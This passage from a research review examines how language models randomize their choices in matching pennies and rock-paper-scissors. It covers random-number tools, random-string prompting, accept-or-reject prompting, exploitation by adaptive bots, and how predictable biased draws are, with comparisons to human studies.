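The remaining errors were about as large as chance alone would produce. Gemma 4 had never chosen the less likely letter without the tool, but with it chose that letter in 663 of 3,840 replies, compared with about 666 expected from correct draws.

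The models nearly always chose the named letter if the random number was below that letter's stated probability. Most of the other replies fit the opposite rule of choosing the letter if the number fell in an equally long interval at the top of the range. Both rules give the right probability, so the models could clearly turn a random number into a choice.

### The same tool in a game

In matching pennies, the models had to decide for themselves whether to randomize and with what probabilities. The next table shows how often each model requested a random number, with the two roles combined, and its average error across both roles and the three values of k. Correct play would still produce an average error of about 1.9 points for the commercial models and 1.0 for the others.

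| | Requests, k = 2 | Requests, k = 4 | Requests, k = 8 | Error without tool | Error with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 100% | 99% | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 86% | 85% | 19.5 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97% | 95% | 93% | 25.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 96% | 68% | 56% | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 87% | 38% | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 98% | 11% | 2% | 18.5 | 19.1 |

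At k = 2, every model used the tool in nearly every decision, and it did improve their randomization. Without the tool, Gemma 4 had picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its Row replies. With the tool, two of its replies to the same prompt agreed half the time, as two fair coin flips would.

At k = 4 and k = 8 combined, Gemma 4 requested a number in 7% of decisions, and it still chose Top at least 96% of the time as Row. Foster concludes that some models decline the tool as their own prize rises. That describes the Row role, but Gemma also used the tool less as k rose when it played Column, whose prizes don't depend on k. Its request rate as Column fell from 98% of decisions at k = 2 to 17% at k = 4 and 3% at k = 8.

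Another explanation that fits both roles is that Gemma 4, Gemini and Qwen3.8 may treat a random number as a way to break ties rather than as protection against an opponent. Without the tool, the models often called their choice arbitrary at k = 2 but found arguments for one action at higher values of k. Foster did not test this explanation directly.

A model that always uses the tool can still play badly, because it has to choose the threshold itself, and a wrong threshold produces the wrong probabilities even if the number is perfectly random. Nemotron requested a number in about 95% of its Column decisions at k = 4 and k = 8, but it played Left 33% of the time at k = 4, where the equilibrium share is 25%, and 31% of the time at k = 8, where it is 12.5%.

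Gemini has the same problem to a greater degree. As Column at k = 4, it requested a random number in 287 of 360 decisions. With a threshold of 25%, it would have played Left in about 72 of those, but it played Left only 13 times in all 360. It must have either set a much lower threshold or ignored many of the numbers.

Qwen3.8's results look different. As Row at k = 8, it requested a random number in 55% of decisions. If it had chosen Top in half of those and played as it did without the tool in the rest, its overall share of Top would have been about 72%, close to the actual 73.7%. The same calculation comes within about two percentage points of its other shares at k = 4 and k = 8. So Qwen3.8 may have used roughly the right probabilities when it randomized, but not randomized often enough.

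Haiku came closest to equilibrium. At k = 4, it played Top 49.7% of the time and Left 28.3% of the time. At k = 8, it played Top 55% of the time and Left 10.6% of the time. Foster's tests found no significant difference between any of these shares and the equilibrium ones, though with 360 replies each, the tests could miss a difference of several percentage points.

These results suggest that much of Haiku's problem without a tool was making the random draw. It had chosen Top at least 95% of the time at the two higher prizes. Gemma 4 had a further problem, because it declined a random number that it knew how to use. But the prompt with the tool also suggested that randomness might be relevant and gave the model an extra turn to think. Foster notes that the comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the number itself.

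When someone knows the right probabilities, Foster advises stating them in the prompt and supplying a random-number tool. With the tool alone, four of the six models were still measurably exploitable.

A model also has to call the tool correctly. In Foster's first run with Nemotron, only 85.5% of decisions were valid. The others failed mostly because the reply ran too long or wrapped the request in formatting that the software did not recognize. Foster doubled the length limit, relaxed the format requirements and started again. In a separate test on open-ended questions, Misaki and Akiba found that DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, often got the names or arguments of their random-number functions wrong.

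### Writing a random string

Misaki and Akiba's own method, String Seed of Thought, needs no tool. The prompt tells the model to write a complex random string with no obvious pattern and then to base every random decision on it, using the whole string. The sampler supplies the randomness as it draws each token of the string. The model then has to turn the string into an answer by a fixed calculation.

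The prompt doesn't specify the calculation. When all options should be equally likely, DeepSeek-R1 usually chose a simple one:

1. Write a string of characters.
2. Replace each character with its number in ASCII, a standard code for letters, digits and symbols.
3. Add the numbers.
4. Divide the sum by the number of options and keep the remainder.
5. Choose the option that the remainder stands for.

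Suppose the string is "k7Qz" and the options are rock (remainder 0), paper (1) and scissors (2). The four character codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is scissors. Changing any one character can change the answer. If the last character had been "y" instead, the sum would have been 364 and the answer paper.

For unequal probabilities, the model can divide by a larger number and give each option a share of the remainders. To choose heads 30% of the time, it can divide by 100 and answer heads if the remainder is below 30. The string above leaves a remainder of 65, so the answer would be tails.

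For unequal targets, DeepSeek-R1 often used a more elaborate calculation called a rolling hash. The calculation starts from zero, and for each character in the string it multiplies the running number by 256, adds the character's code and keeps the remainder after dividing by 100. In one example from Misaki and Akiba, the string begins "8sD", which takes the running number to 56, then 51, then 24. After all 31 characters the number was 29, which is below 30, so the model answered heads.

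Unlike a plain sum, this calculation depends on the order of the characters. But poorly chosen numbers can leave most of the string unused. Because 256 is even, only the last character determines whether the running number is odd or even. That hardly matters for a 30/70 choice, but a coin flip decided by odd or even would use only one of the 31 characters.

### Why many biased characters can give a fair choice

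When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state a random number directly, its answers clustered near the middle of the range. Calculating the number from a string the model writes helps because the calculation combines many separate choices, none of which has to be fair.

Take a coin flip that depends on whether the sum is odd. Suppose each character has an odd code only 10% of the time, independently of the others. For a string of n characters, the probability of an odd sum is

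½ − ½ × 0.8ⁿ

This is 10% for one character, 44.6% for ten and 49.9% for thirty. Each extra character shrinks the remaining bias by a fifth.

Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result for the sum and remainder, assuming the characters are independent. Their bound depends on how far each character's remainder is from an even spread over the options, measured by total variation distance. The bias of the final choice is at most the product of these distances, each doubled, times a constant that grows with the number of options. If most of the distances are below one half, the bound shrinks exponentially as the string gets longer. In the coin example each distance is 0.4, so each additional character multiplies the bound by 0.8.

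A language model chooses each character based on the ones before it, so the characters in its text aren't independent. The second theorem allows for this, provided that every character in the alphabet keeps some minimum probability whatever has come before. The rule that converts the string into a number must also be chosen at random from a family in which two different strings rarely give the same result. The bias then again has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially with the string's length, except for a small chance of choosing a rule for which the bound fails.

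Both theorems describe the underlying probabilities and allow separately for chance variation in a limited number of replies. They also apply to unequal targets when many equally likely numbers are divided among the options, as in the 30/70 example.

Misaki and Akiba checked whether real strings meet these conditions, using 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1 averaging about 45 characters. The remainders of nearby characters were almost independent, but the minimum-probability condition held less well. After some characters, the least likely next character was only about a tenth as likely as it would be under an even spread. Misaki and Akiba looked only one character back, so they could have missed longer patterns.

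The theorems also assume that the model does the arithmetic correctly and that its rule doesn't depend on the string, and a model can violate either assumption. The prompt has the model write the string first and then work out a rule, so it could in principle settle on a rule that produces the answer it already favors.

### How much the strings help

The earlier comparison of reasoning and ordinary models gave the five models' results without a string. The table below shows how adding a string changed the total variation distance for two targets whose options have unequal probabilities. In the nine-option target, one option has a probability of 36% and the others 8% each. The figures are averages over ten batches of 100 answers, so even a random-number generator scores above zero.

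| | 30/70, no string | 30/70, with string | Nine options, no string | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Random-number generator | 0.040 | | 0.128 | |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came about as close to the targets as the generator did. The other three models also improved a great deal, but o4-mini still missed the 30/70 target by 13 percentage points in a typical batch. The string reduced the error in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and target. A much shorter version of the prompt worked about as well for DeepSeek-R1, the one model on which Misaki and Akiba tried it.

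The exception was QwQ-32B on a fair coin. Its score got only slightly worse, but in 947 of the 1,000 replies examined, the string began with the digit 7. Most replies used the whole string, so this did no harm, but 50 used only the first character. In 45 of those 50, that character was 7, and 43 of the 45 gave tails.

Longer strings should help according to the theorems, but they also require more arithmetic, so the model has more chances to make mistakes. When Misaki and Akiba told DeepSeek-R1 how long to make its strings, its distance from the nine-option target was 0.446 with 8 characters, 0.222 with 16 and 0.141 with 24. The distance rose to 0.264 with 128 characters, which they attribute to arithmetic errors.

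Small models had more trouble. Writing a string raised Qwen3-1.7B's Jensen–Shannon score on a fair coin from 21 to 107, on a scale where 216 means the same side every time. Qwen3-4B also got worse on both targets with equal chances, though it improved on the unequal ones. But a version of Qwen3-4B with more training in reasoning improved on all five targets, so size isn't the only factor.

A reasoning model may also invent a calculation that never uses the string. Misaki and Akiba therefore stress that the prompt should make the model write out its working. In a contest, however, anyone who can read the string and the rule can work out the answer.

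The method also depends on the sampler. At temperature zero, a model given the same prompt would normally write the same string and reach the same answer. Misaki and Akiba got varied strings at that setting by showing the model its earlier strings and asking for another. Longer reasoning made the strings more complex, but someone with the same model, prompt and software could still reproduce them, so they weren't necessarily unpredictable.

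Like the random-number tool, the string helps a model draw an option at random but doesn't help it work out the right probabilities. Most of these tests gave the model the target probabilities. When a model used the method in rock-paper-scissors, the prompt told it to choose its moves at random from the equilibrium strategy, so it only had to recall that the three moves are equally likely.

### Strings and prompts chosen by someone else

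If the user's software puts a fresh random string in each prompt, the model only has to calculate a choice from it. Because the randomness comes from outside the model, this method could work even at temperature zero. Misaki and Akiba tested it with DeepSeek-R1 on choices among 2 to 64 options. The supplied strings improved the model's draws, which shows that it could turn outside randomness into a choice. Strings it wrote itself worked better when the probabilities were unequal. Misaki and Akiba suggest that this is because the model writes strings of a length and type that are easier for it to use.

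Gu and colleagues likewise found that models can convert a supplied seed into a draw, or simulate a random-number generator in their text, but that both methods take a lot of computation. A program can do the same calculation almost instantly. Software that already generates a random string for every prompt could usually make the draw itself once it has the probabilities. Converting a string makes more sense when the model works out the probabilities during its reasoning and has no tool to call.

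Misaki and Akiba also tried varying the prompt, using 50 paraphrases and shuffling the order of the options. This worked best of the alternatives when every option should be equally likely, because shuffling cancels a preference for a position in the list. It did worse when the target probabilities were unequal. A model that always picks the first option will pick each one equally often if the order is random, but shuffling doesn't make it pick one option half the time and split the rest among the others.

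### Asking the model to accept or reject a draw

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) give the model a possible answer and ask it only whether to keep that answer. They adapted this from rejection sampling, a standard statistical method for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another.

Suppose the target is "1" with probability 30% and "0" otherwise, and the proposed answers come from a fair coin. Ordinary rejection sampling keeps every proposed 0 but keeps a proposed 1 with probability 3/7, and it draws a new proposal after each rejection. Out of 140 proposals, about 70 are 0s, which all stay, and about 70 are 1s, of which about 30 stay. That leaves about 100 answers, about 30% of them 1s.

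In the language-model version, the prompt describes the target and the proposal distribution and gives one proposed answer. The model explains its reasoning, then accepts or rejects the answer. The proposals supply part of the randomness, but the model must supply the rest when it decides whether to keep the less likely answer.

Xiao and colleagues tested every whole-number probability from 0% to 100%, with 100 answers for each. When Llama 3.1 70B drew its answers directly, its error averaged about 20 percentage points across four phrasings of the request. When it instead accepted or rejected proposed answers, the average fell to about 6 points. They also report substantial improvements for GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B.

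Changing only the prompt's wording made a large difference to Llama's direct draws. Llama's error averaged about 25 points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and about 12 when the prompt gave both probabilities in the best order. But the best wording differed between models, so rewording the prompt was not a dependable way to reduce the error.

Accepting or rejecting proposals helps even though the model is still making a random yes-or-no decision, partly because that decision affects the result less. If the target is 50% 1s, the model should accept every proposal, so the coin supplies all the randomness. If the target is 40%, it should accept every 0 and two-thirds of the 1s. A model that always takes the likelier option would accept all the 1s too and give a 1 half the time, an error of 10 points. If the same model drew directly, it would never answer 1, an error of 40 points.

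The benefit disappears when one answer should be rare. For a target of 30%, the model should accept a proposed 1 with probability 43%. If it always takes the likelier option, it rejects every proposed 1 and so never answers 1, just as it would without the method. Across all 101 probabilities, such a model would have an average error of about 14 points with the method and 25 without it. Llama did better than this, so it must not always have taken the likelier option when deciding whether to accept a proposal. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the algorithm and partly to the wording of the prompt.

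The method requires extra calls because each rejected proposal must be replaced. If a fair coin supplies the proposals, it takes one call per answer at a target of 50% and an average of nearly two when one answer is very rare. The method also assumes that the target probabilities are known. Anyone who knows them and has a fair coin could use the coin to pick the final answer directly, which would avoid any error from the model.

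## Repeated games against opponents that learn

A random-number tool or a random string can give a model the right overall frequencies, but the order of its choices can still give it away. In matching pennies, a player who shows each side half the time but switches sides with probability s loses an average of 2s − 1 points a round to an opponent who always bets on a switch. That is a full point for a player who alternates every time, and zero only if s is one half. (If s is below one half, the opponent can bet on a repeat instead.)

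A fixed quota also reveals information, even if the order is random. Suppose a player shuffles five cards marked heads and five marked tails and plays them one at a time. An opponent who counts the cards always knows the last one, and by betting each time on the side with more cards left will guess about 6.5 of the ten correctly, instead of 5. That is a gain of about 0.3 points a round.

### Choosing with a record of past choices

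In one version of Foster's task with prescribed probabilities, each model made ten decisions in a row. The prompt listed the model's earlier choices and stated that every decision used the same probabilities. In a control version, the model made the same series of decisions without seeing its earlier choices. The models reasoned before answering and had no random-number tool. The table shows how often they chose the named letter when its prescribed probability was 50%.

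| | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 | 66% | 50% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 88% | 65% |

The record nearly eliminated five of the six models' bias in how often they chose each letter, but Foster found that these five switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. Independent draws would switch in about half. In matching pennies, an opponent who bet on a switch would have gained between 0.6 and 0.98 points a round against them. Nemotron, the sixth model, switched in only 41% of consecutive decisions, but it still favored the named letter, choosing it eight or nine times out of ten in 26 of its 48 sequences.

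The letter counts were also too even. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's 48 contained exactly five of each letter. Ten fair coin flips split evenly about a quarter of the time, so independent draws would have produced about 12 such sequences per model.

When the probabilities were unequal, the three commercial models and Nemotron still gave the likelier letter almost every time. Haiku chose the less likely letter in 5 of 960 decisions, when correct draws would have produced about 166. At some targets, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 instead tended to keep each letter's count within a sequence close to its target share. At a target of one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences and Qwen3.8 did so in 41, compared with about 12 for independent draws. Across all the unequal targets, both models chose the less likely letter in about 9% of decisions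 instead of the correct 17%, and they almost never chose it in the first decision of a sequence.

These models seem to have used the record of past choices to bring their totals closer to the target, whereas a player making independent draws would ignore it. This resembles the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. It was also a fairly natural response to the prompt, which displayed the past choices and didn't mention an opponent, so the models had no stated reason to hide a pattern. Foster leaves open whether adaptive opponents would learn to exploit such biases in practice.

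### Several answers in one reply

A model also has its earlier choices in context when a prompt asks for several answers at once. Yang and Zhang asked for two independent answers in one reply, each "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise. The frequency of "1" in the first answer changed abruptly at p = 0.5, as it had for single answers.

As p rose toward one half, the second answer was "1" increasingly often, reaching nearly every time at 49%. Just above one half, it dropped to almost never being "1", then rose again. The model appears to have compensated for its first answer. At 49% the first answer is "0", so a "1" brings the pair close to the requested share, and at 51% the first answer is "1", so a "0" does the same. Because the pair contains one of each in both cases, anyone who has seen the first answer can predict the second.

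All five models tested showed the zigzag. When Yang and Zhang asked for three answers, the third answer showed a more complicated pattern, with two separate drops as p increased.

The average of the answers in a reply moved closer to the target as the number of answers increased. Yang and Zhang measured this with a score based on the area between the model's response curve and the correct straight line. A curve that is a perfect step scores 1, and one that matches the line exactly scores 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average scored 0.501 with two answers per reply, 0.246 with three and 0.138 with ten.

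That improvement doesn't require any randomness. Suppose a model simply rounds, always giving the number of 1s closest to the target. With two answers, it gives no 1s when p is below 25%, one when p is between 25% and 75%, and two when p is above 75%. As p rises, its average share of 1s climbs in steps, which get smaller as the number of answers grows. With n answers, the score is 1/n, or 0.5, 0.33 and 0.1 for the three lengths tested. Gemini's scores are close to these, although its score for three answers is better than rounding alone would give.

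The number of 1s per reply also varied too little. Yang and Zhang collected 1,000 replies of ten answers each, with the probability of a 1 set at 15%. Independent draws would produce no 1s in about 20% of replies, exactly one in 35%, two in 28%, and three or more in 18%. Most models gave exactly one 1 in the great majority of replies, and Qwen 3 gave none in 98.8%.

To get one good draw from a long reply, Yang and Zhang considered keeping only the last answer or picking one at random. Keeping the last answer works poorly because even the ninth and tenth answers were further from the target than the average was. Picking at random would give the right probability if the average share were right, but a model that always writes one "1" in ten gives "1" a 10% chance when the target is 15%.

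*The Illusion of Randomness* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes an older example of the same behavior, an experiment by Liu (2023) in which GPT-4 rolled an imaginary die. Over a long sequence, the numbers came up almost equally often, but the same number appeared twice in a row less often than it would by chance.

### How people randomize over many rounds

People make similar mistakes. O'Neill (1987), in *Nonmetric Test of the Minimax Theory of Two-Person Zerosum Games*, had 25 pairs of people play a card game 105 times. Each player held an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both showed a card at the same time. One player won if they showed two jokers or two different non-joker cards. The other player won otherwise. In equilibrium, each player shows the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20%.

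The group's overall frequencies came close to these figures. But Brown and Rosenthal (1990) re-examined the data and found that many individuals were far from the equilibrium mix and that their choices depended on what had happened in earlier rounds. According to Foster, average play in laboratory games commonly looks like equilibrium even though individual players depart from it.

In *Generation of Random Series in Two-Person Strictly Competitive Games*, Rapoport and Budescu (1992) tested whether competition makes people more random. Some subjects played repeated matching pennies against an opponent, while others tried to imitate a series of coin tosses. The players' choices were closer to independent draws than the imitated tosses were. People who imitate a coin tend to switch between heads and tails too often, and facing an opponent who could exploit this habit reduced it but did not eliminate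 it.

Experience and high stakes also help people randomize. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders (2001) studied where professional tennis players aimed their serves in ten major matches. A server can aim left or right, and the receiver tries to anticipate the direction. If servers mix correctly, they win the same share of points serving in either direction. The players' winning rates were consistent with equilibrium, but they changed direction somewhat too often for their serves to be independent draws.

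Foster's record task had no opponent and was closer to imitating coin tosses than to playing a game, so it can't show whether competition would make the models less regular, as it does people. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's repeated matching pennies, the models did have an opponent, and the larger ones still switched sides frequently. But those were older models playing copies of themselves, and a model has no incentive to drop a pattern that its opponent doesn't exploit.

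### What an opponent can learn from separate games

An opponent can learn a model's habits without a long match by watching the same model play other people. To measure how much an opponent could learn this way, Guo and colleagues had 20 models each play 100 single games of rock-paper-scissors, each in a new conversation. The prompt told the model to reason about the Nash equilibrium before choosing a move.

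Every model's stated strategy correctly gave each move a probability of one third, but the models' actual choices were less even. The total variation distance from equal thirds can be at most 0.667, when a model always plays the same move, and 100 fair draws would average about 0.06. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest distance, 0.107, and half the models were above 0.3. Qwen-2.5-Max scored 0.667, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were all above 0.63, so each of these four played its most frequent move at least 97% of the time. An opponent who had seen a handful of these games could beat any of the four in almost every new one.

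Most models favored rock, even though Guo and colleagues found that "paper" was more common than "rock" in all the large text collections they examined. When they replaced the three words with meaningless ten-letter strings, the choices remained far from equal, so neither the frequency of the words nor their associations can fully explain the bias.

The order in which the prompt listed the moves also mattered, but its effect varied by model. Eleven of the 20 models favored rock in all six orders. GPT-4.5 usually played the move that beats the first one listed. It played paper in about 70% of games when rock came first, scissors in about half when paper came first, and rock in about 75% when scissors came first. Its replies suggest that it treated the first-listed move as the opponent's likely choice. An opponent who knew the prompt could therefore exploit this pattern by playing the move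 that beats GPT-4.5's usual choice.

Each game started fresh, so the study doesn't measure patterns from one round to the next. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

### A habit that one bot rewards and another punishes

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) examines patterns between rounds. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each played three 50-round matches against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and saw the result of each round before the next.

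The two players divided four points in each round: two each for a tie, four to nothing when rock beat scissors, and three to one for any other win. In equilibrium, a player chooses paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who chooses each move a third of the time can be exploited, because an opponent who always plays rock averages 2.33 points a round instead of 2.

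Overall, the models played each of the three moves about a third of the time, as did people in an earlier study with the same payoffs. For the models, this may not be a failure to calculate. They were told only that a win pays more than a tie and a tie more than a loss, so they had to infer the actual payoffs from the results of each round.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether a player's next move depended on whether they had just won, lost or tied. It did for 36 of 90 people and for 63 of the 126 records of a model's play. The people's habits varied, but the models mostly shared the habit of switching, after a loss, to the move that would have beaten the opponent's last move. After losing with rock to paper, for example, a model would play scissors. GPT-4o and o1 did this after more than 70% of their losses.

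This habit works only if the opponent tends to repeat a winning move. Zheng and colleagues also had each model play two simple bots. After winning a round, one bot repeated its move 80% of the time, while the other switched 80% of the time to the move it had just beaten. A model that lost with rock to paper and then played scissors would usually face paper from the repeating bot and win, but face rock from the switching bot and lose again.

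The table shows how many more rounds each player won than the bot did, on average, in a match of 50.

| | Against the repeating bot | Against the switching bot |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Average of the six models | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| o1 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6.0 | +0.7 |

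The switching bot was easy to beat because it usually repeated its move after losing a round, so a player who had just won could repeat the winning move and win again. People adjusted by repeating winning moves over 20 percentage points more often against this bot than against the other one. The models hardly changed their behavior between the two bots.

The models' better result against the repeating bot is therefore weak evidence that they worked out its strategy, since their existing habit would have beaten it anyway. DeepSeek-R1 lost by the widest margin despite its long reasoning. However, each model played only three matches against each bot, so the differences between models could be partly luck.

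### Newer models beat simple bots more often than people do

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with newer models, reached a more favorable result. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B with 411 people who had played rock-paper-scissors in an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul (2024). Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Each model played every bot 20 times, under instructions based on those given to the people, for a total of 90,000 moves per model. The people made 129,087 moves in total.

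Some of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's previous one. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 beat these bots more often than people did. The models found the patterns sooner, and they also did better against two complicated bots that people beat no more often than random play would. By the end of a game, however, people won about as often as the stronger models. Neither people nor models made progress against the most complicated of these bots.

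GPT-OSS 120B did worse as its games went on. Wang and colleagues suspect it could not make good use of the growing history. They contrast their results with a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues. In that study, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play against bots over ten rounds, and GPT-4 could model its opponent only in a basic way and still did worse than people.

To find out what might explain the differences, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and revises programs to improve their score on a task, in this case predicting a player's next move. For each kind of player, they examined the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one.

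The programs differed mainly in how they represented the opponent. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models kept these counts separately for each possible previous move, which lets a player notice, for instance, that the opponent usually follows rock with paper. The program for GPT-5.1 kept an even larger table of counts. Wang and colleagues present these programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as descriptions of what happens inside a model or a person.

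### Exploiting a pattern and hiding one

Beating a patterned bot is a different skill from being hard to beat, and the two can conflict. For example, one bot usually plays the move that beats the opponent's previous one. After a player's rock, it will probably play paper, so the player's best reply is scissors. By the same reasoning, the best move after scissors is paper, and after paper it is rock. A player who understands the bot therefore repeats this cycle and wins about 90% of the rounds. But the cycle is predictable, and if the bot switched to anticipating it, the bot would win every round.

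A high score against such bots therefore shows that a model can find patterns in their moves, but not that it can keep its own moves unpredictable. A player who chose among the three moves at random with equal probability would win only a third of the rounds on average against any of the 15 bots, far fewer than the best models won against the simpler ones.

Some of the bots in Wang and colleagues' study exploit patterns in a player's moves. These adaptive bots track how the player's moves depend on earlier ones, predict the next move and always play the counter to it. Both people and models mostly won less often against them than against the bots with fixed rules.

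An adaptive bot can also be exploited, because it predicts its opponent's moves by a fixed method. A player who worked out the prediction would know the bot's next move and could beat it every time. The programs that AlphaEvolve found suggest that neither the people nor the models did much of this. Each program predicts the opponent's next move from the opponent's past moves, without allowing for an opponent who is also making predictions, which puts it at level 1 in the level-k models that describe one-shot play. The people also had reason not to expect an adaptive opponent, because their instructions said that the bot's strategy was fixed.

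A model that exploits simple bots also needs to detect when it is losing more than chance would explain, and then be able to return to random play. Most of the models in Zheng and colleagues' study kept the same pattern of play while losing to a bot that used only two simple rules.

### Random strings against pattern-finding bots

Misaki and Akiba tested the second of these abilities with String Seed of Thought, their prompt that tells a model to write a random string and use it to compute a choice. The opponents were the ten highest-ranked bots, called "Black Belt", in a public collection of rock-paper-scissors programs designed to find and exploit patterns. Each match lasted 100 rounds, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The bots had access to both players' earlier moves, but the model did not.

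With the string prompt, the model's average score was close to zero, the score expected from equilibrium play. With only an instruction to choose at random, it scored lower because its moves were still biased. When it could choose freely, it lost consistently.

A player who picks each move a third of the time will average zero in the long run, but luck typically moves the score of a single 100-round match about 8 points above or below that. Over ten matches, the average typically lands within about 3 points of zero. An average near zero is therefore consistent with correct play, but ten matches are too few to detect a small bias that loses the model a point or two per match.

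Hiding the history from the model also made one part of the task easier. If a model gets the same prompt in a new conversation every round, it can't see its earlier moves or their results, so it can't alternate, fill a quota or change its move after a loss. Its moves are independent draws, even if some are more likely than others. The bots could then profit only from moves that came up too often, and the string prompt mostly removed that bias. The matches therefore show that the method can produce good draws against strong opponents, but they don't show that a model would avoid patterns if it could see its own past moves.

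In a separate test without an opponent, Misaki and Akiba had DeepSeek-R1 make 100 choices in sequence, with its earlier choices included in the prompt. These choices matched the target frequencies less closely than those made with the string prompt. The comparison measured only frequencies, so it doesn't show whether the sequence was predictable.

A simple precaution for someone who delegates repeated decisions to a model is to make each draw in a new conversation that contains the probabilities but not the record of earlier rounds. However, a model that sees no history cannot take advantage of a weak opponent. Alternatively, the model could study the history to set the probabilities, and software could then make the draw with a random-number generator. The opponent could still exploit bad probabilities, but not the order of the draws. None of these experiments tested that arrangement against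 an opponent that learns.

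## How well a predictor can do against a model that wants to be unpredictable

A predictor is any person or machine that tries to forecast an agent's choice. Even when a model's draws are independent, how well a predictor can forecast them depends on the model's probabilities and on how much the predictor knows about the draw.

### Two limits on accuracy

Suppose an agent picks action i with probability pᵢ, and a predictor knows these probabilities but has no other information about the draw. The predictor does best by guessing the most likely action, which is right with probability max pᵢ.

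A predictor who doesn't know the agent's probabilities but has a copy of the agent can run the copy once and guess whatever it does. If the agent picks action i with probability pᵢ, then the agent and the copy both pick it with probability pᵢ², so the guess is right with probability Σ pᵢ².

| Agent's probabilities | Best single guess | One run of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 52% |
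| 90/10 | 90% | 82% |
| 99/1 | 99% | 98% |

For the 90/10 agent, the copy is right with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. It does worse than always guessing the common action, which is right 90% of the time, because the copy picks the rare action in one run out of ten and is usually wrong when it does. Running the copy three times and taking the majority raises the accuracy to about 88%. More runs bring it closer to the 90% limit.

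A predictor can be accurate without earning a high payoff. In Foster's asymmetric matching pennies with a prize multiplier of 8, Column should play Right 87.5% of the time. A predictor who always guesses Right is correct seven times out of eight, yet Row averages $187.50 from either action and gains nothing from the forecast. If Column instead played 50/50 to be as hard to guess as possible, Row could always play Top and average $450. An agent that wants to be safe needs to play the equilibrium probabilities, which are not always equal.

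### How many choices a predictor needs to see

Suppose an agent picks A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%, independently each time. A predictor who doesn't know these probabilities watches n choices and assumes the more frequent action is the more likely one.

The number of As averages 0.6n, with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49√n. The predictor goes wrong only if A comes up in fewer than half of the choices, which means at least 0.1n below its average. A bell-shaped count stays above a point 1.645 standard deviations below its average 95% of the time, so the predictor needs

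0.1n = 1.645 × 0.49√n

This gives √n ≈ 8.06 and n ≈ 65. After about 65 choices, the predictor has identified the likelier action with 95% confidence.

For any probability p above one half, the same calculation gives the number of observations needed as n ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)². A 55/45 agent takes about 270 observations and a 51/49 agent about 6,800. The predictor also earns less from these smaller biases. In matching pennies, betting on the likelier side earns 0.2 points a round against a 60/40 player but only 0.02 against a 51/49 player. Three observations are enough for a 90/10 agent, since the majority of three is the likelier action 97% of the time. Most of the models Foster tested without a random-number tool were at least that lopsided when they played Row at the two higher prizes.

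### A record of past choices

People built machines to exploit such records long before language models existed. In 1953, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine at Bell Laboratories that played matching pennies against his colleagues. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how the machine worked and simulates it in software.

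The machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether the player won or lost the round before last, whether they then repeated or switched their choice, and whether they won or lost the last round. For each situation, it stored whether the player had repeated or switched next on the last two occasions. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted the same behavior again. Otherwise it played at random, according to the passages of Shannon's memo in Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023).

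A player who switches sides every round would soon start losing to the machine. Once the machine has recorded two switches after the sequence "lost, switched, lost", it predicts another switch the next time the sequence occurs, and wins. That win repeats the sequence, so the machine wins every round from then on. Five of the six models in Foster's record task switched in at least 80% of consecutive decisions, so the machine would beat them easily.

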